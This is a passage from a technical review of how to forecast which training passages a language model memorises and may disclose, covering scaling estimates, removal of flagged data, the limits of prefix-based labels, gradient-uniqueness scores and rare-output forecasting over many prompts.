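The estimate for code is imprecise because it rests on only five model sizes. The 95% confidence interval for b runs from 0.15 to 0.72, so the increase could be from 1.4 to 5.2 times. In pre-trained models, Carlini and colleagues had found instead that each tenfold increase in size added a similar number of percentage points. A forecast for pre-training must also account for the amount of data. Wei and colleagues varied both model size and dataset size in their main Hubble experiment, but they used only two of each, which can show the direction of each effect but not the shape of the curve.

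### Removing the flagged passages

If the predictions are right, removing the riskiest passages before fine-tuning should reduce memorisation. Borkar and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B and compared it with removing a random 10% of the data. The table gives the share of passages the model memorised.

| Text | Full data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
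| Web pages | 0.039% | 0.040% | 0% | 0% |
| Old books | 0.072% | 0.067% | 0.003% | 0% |
| Mathematical pages | 0.86% | 0.85% | 0.45% | 0.01% |
| Code | 3.72% | 3.65% | 3.04% | 1.87% |
| Chats | 4.87% | 4.54% | 4.32% | 2.90% |

Removing the top 10% barely affected the model's usefulness. Perplexity on new text of the same kind rose by at most 1.6%, and accuracy on five standard tests changed by at most 1.7 percentage points. Most of these results come from a single fine-tuning run, but the researchers repeated the code experiment three times with almost identical results.

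For code, the reduction is smaller than the classifier's recall would suggest. In the held-out test, the top 10% contained 86.0% of the passages that Qwen memorised. If removing them had no other effect, the memorised share should have fallen from 3.72% to about 0.6% (3.72% × 0.14 / 0.9), but it fell only to 1.87%. This comparison is rough because the held-out test implies that Qwen memorised about 2% of the code passages, not 3.72%, so the two experiments may have counted memorised passages differently.

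Another possible explanation is that the model memorised passages that it otherwise would not have. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. The researchers tested an attack that guesses whether an image was in the training data, then removed the 5,000 most vulnerable of 50,000 images and retrained the model. The attack's success rate on the remaining images fell only by about half, because images that had been relatively safe became the new outliers. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues found a similar effect in language models in their study of personal details. A developer who removes flagged passages should therefore test the retrained model instead of assuming that the remaining passages are safe.

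### What a low score means

The classifier forecasts only the result of one prefix test with greedy decoding. A low score does not show that another prompt or decoding method will also fail to extract the memorised text.

A classifier trained on greedy results would learn to treat a passage as safe even if sampling would often produce it. The labels can also change for trivial reasons, which limits how reliable any forecast of them can be. Eichin and colleagues could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the sequences that the 2023 study had recorded as memorised. They attribute this mostly to small numerical differences between computers, which can change a token and prevent an exact match.

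A less strict label partly solves this problem. In a further test on Qwen, Borkar and colleagues counted near-verbatim continuations as memorised, and the AUC was still 0.960 for code and 0.931 for chats. But these labels still depend on the true prefix.

The position of the prefix also matters. The Pythia study tested only the first 64 tokens of each 2,048-token sequence, about 3% of the text, so a sequence labelled as not memorised could contain a memorised passage further on. Xu and colleagues found that models can recall the start of a repeated text much better than the rest, and *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) confirmed this, so a sequence labelled as memorised could be memorised only near its start.

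Context can also change whether a passage appears after the same prefix, as the experiments with added documents showed. And a high score doesn't mean users are likely to see the passage, because few people will type its first 50 tokens.

### Scores that do not depend on a prompt

One alternative is to measure how much a passage influences the weights, without choosing a prompt. Abdelghafar, Aliakbarpour and Jermaine (2025), in *Auditing Information Disclosure During LLM-Scale Gradient Descent Using Gradient Uniqueness*, compare the change each training example makes with the changes from other examples. If g is the gradient for an example, its score at one training step is

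uniqueness = gᵀS⁻¹g

where S combines the gradients of the other examples in the batch. The score is high when the example pushes the weights in a direction that the others do not. The researchers prove that an example's total score over training sets an upper limit on how much the finished model can reveal about whether that example was in the training data. In principle, this limit applies to any prompt, though their practical method uses each batch as a stand-in for the full dataset.

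Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 400 sentences, half of them common facts and half absurd claims, such as one about spaghetti growing in underwater caves. They then gave the model the first 12 tokens of each sentence. It completed all of the 20 highest-scoring sentences and 35 of the top 40. It completed 5 sentences in one random sample of 20 and 9 in another.

This is good evidence that the score identifies extractable sentences, but the test again used the true prefix. The score is also available only during training, so developers can't use it to predict memorisation in advance. A model can still disclose text that has a low score. Abdelghafar and colleagues point out that a model may recite a well-known sentence whose score is low, because training on it taught the model little that was new. The same is probably true of a private passage with many copies, since each copy pushes the weights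 in much the same direction.

### Forecasting disclosure over many prompts

Forecasting disclosure also requires predicting what people will type. *Malicious and Unintentional Disclosure Risks in Large Language Models for Code Generation* (Rabin, 2025) measured separately how often OLMo models revealed sensitive information to users who were not looking for it and to attackers who knew part of the training data. The risk varied with the type of prompt and information. The same changes to the training data could raise one risk while lowering the other, so a single risk score for each passage would hide this difference.

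No published study seems to have forecast which memorised passages a model will disclose over a range of prompts. The closest method is for other kinds of rare output. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to estimate how likely a model is to give dangerous chemical or biological instructions when it receives far more prompts than its developers tested.

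For each test prompt, they measured the probability of the unwanted output, even when it was far too small for the output to appear in an ordinary test. They then looked at how the highest probabilities rose with the number of prompts. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one prompt in n reaches. Their method assumes that, for large n,

log(1/Q(n)) = A × n⁻ᵇ

and estimates the constants A and b from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

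Suppose one prompt in 100 gives the output a probability of at least 10⁻⁹, and one in 1,000 gives it at least 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 9 to 6, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. One prompt in 10,000 should then reach 10⁻⁴, and one in a million should reach about 0.017. A test with 1,000 prompts would almost certainly not produce the output, but the output could become a real risk after release.

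Jones and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The forecast depends heavily on which prompts happen to be in the test, because it uses only the ten highest values.

The method could probably be adapted to memorised text. In one version, the team directly calculated the probability of a specific unwanted sentence, as Hayes and colleagues did for training passages. A developer could choose a sensitive passage, calculate its probability after each of a thousand ordinary prompts, use the results to make a forecast, and check that forecast against a much larger set of prompts.

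Memorised text may be harder to forecast, however. The formula assumes that the probabilities rise smoothly as the number of prompts grows. If a passage appears only after a particular sentence, a small test may contain no prompt close to that sentence, and the highest probabilities in the test would not reveal the sudden jump. The method also assumes that the test prompts are a fair sample of those that people will later use.
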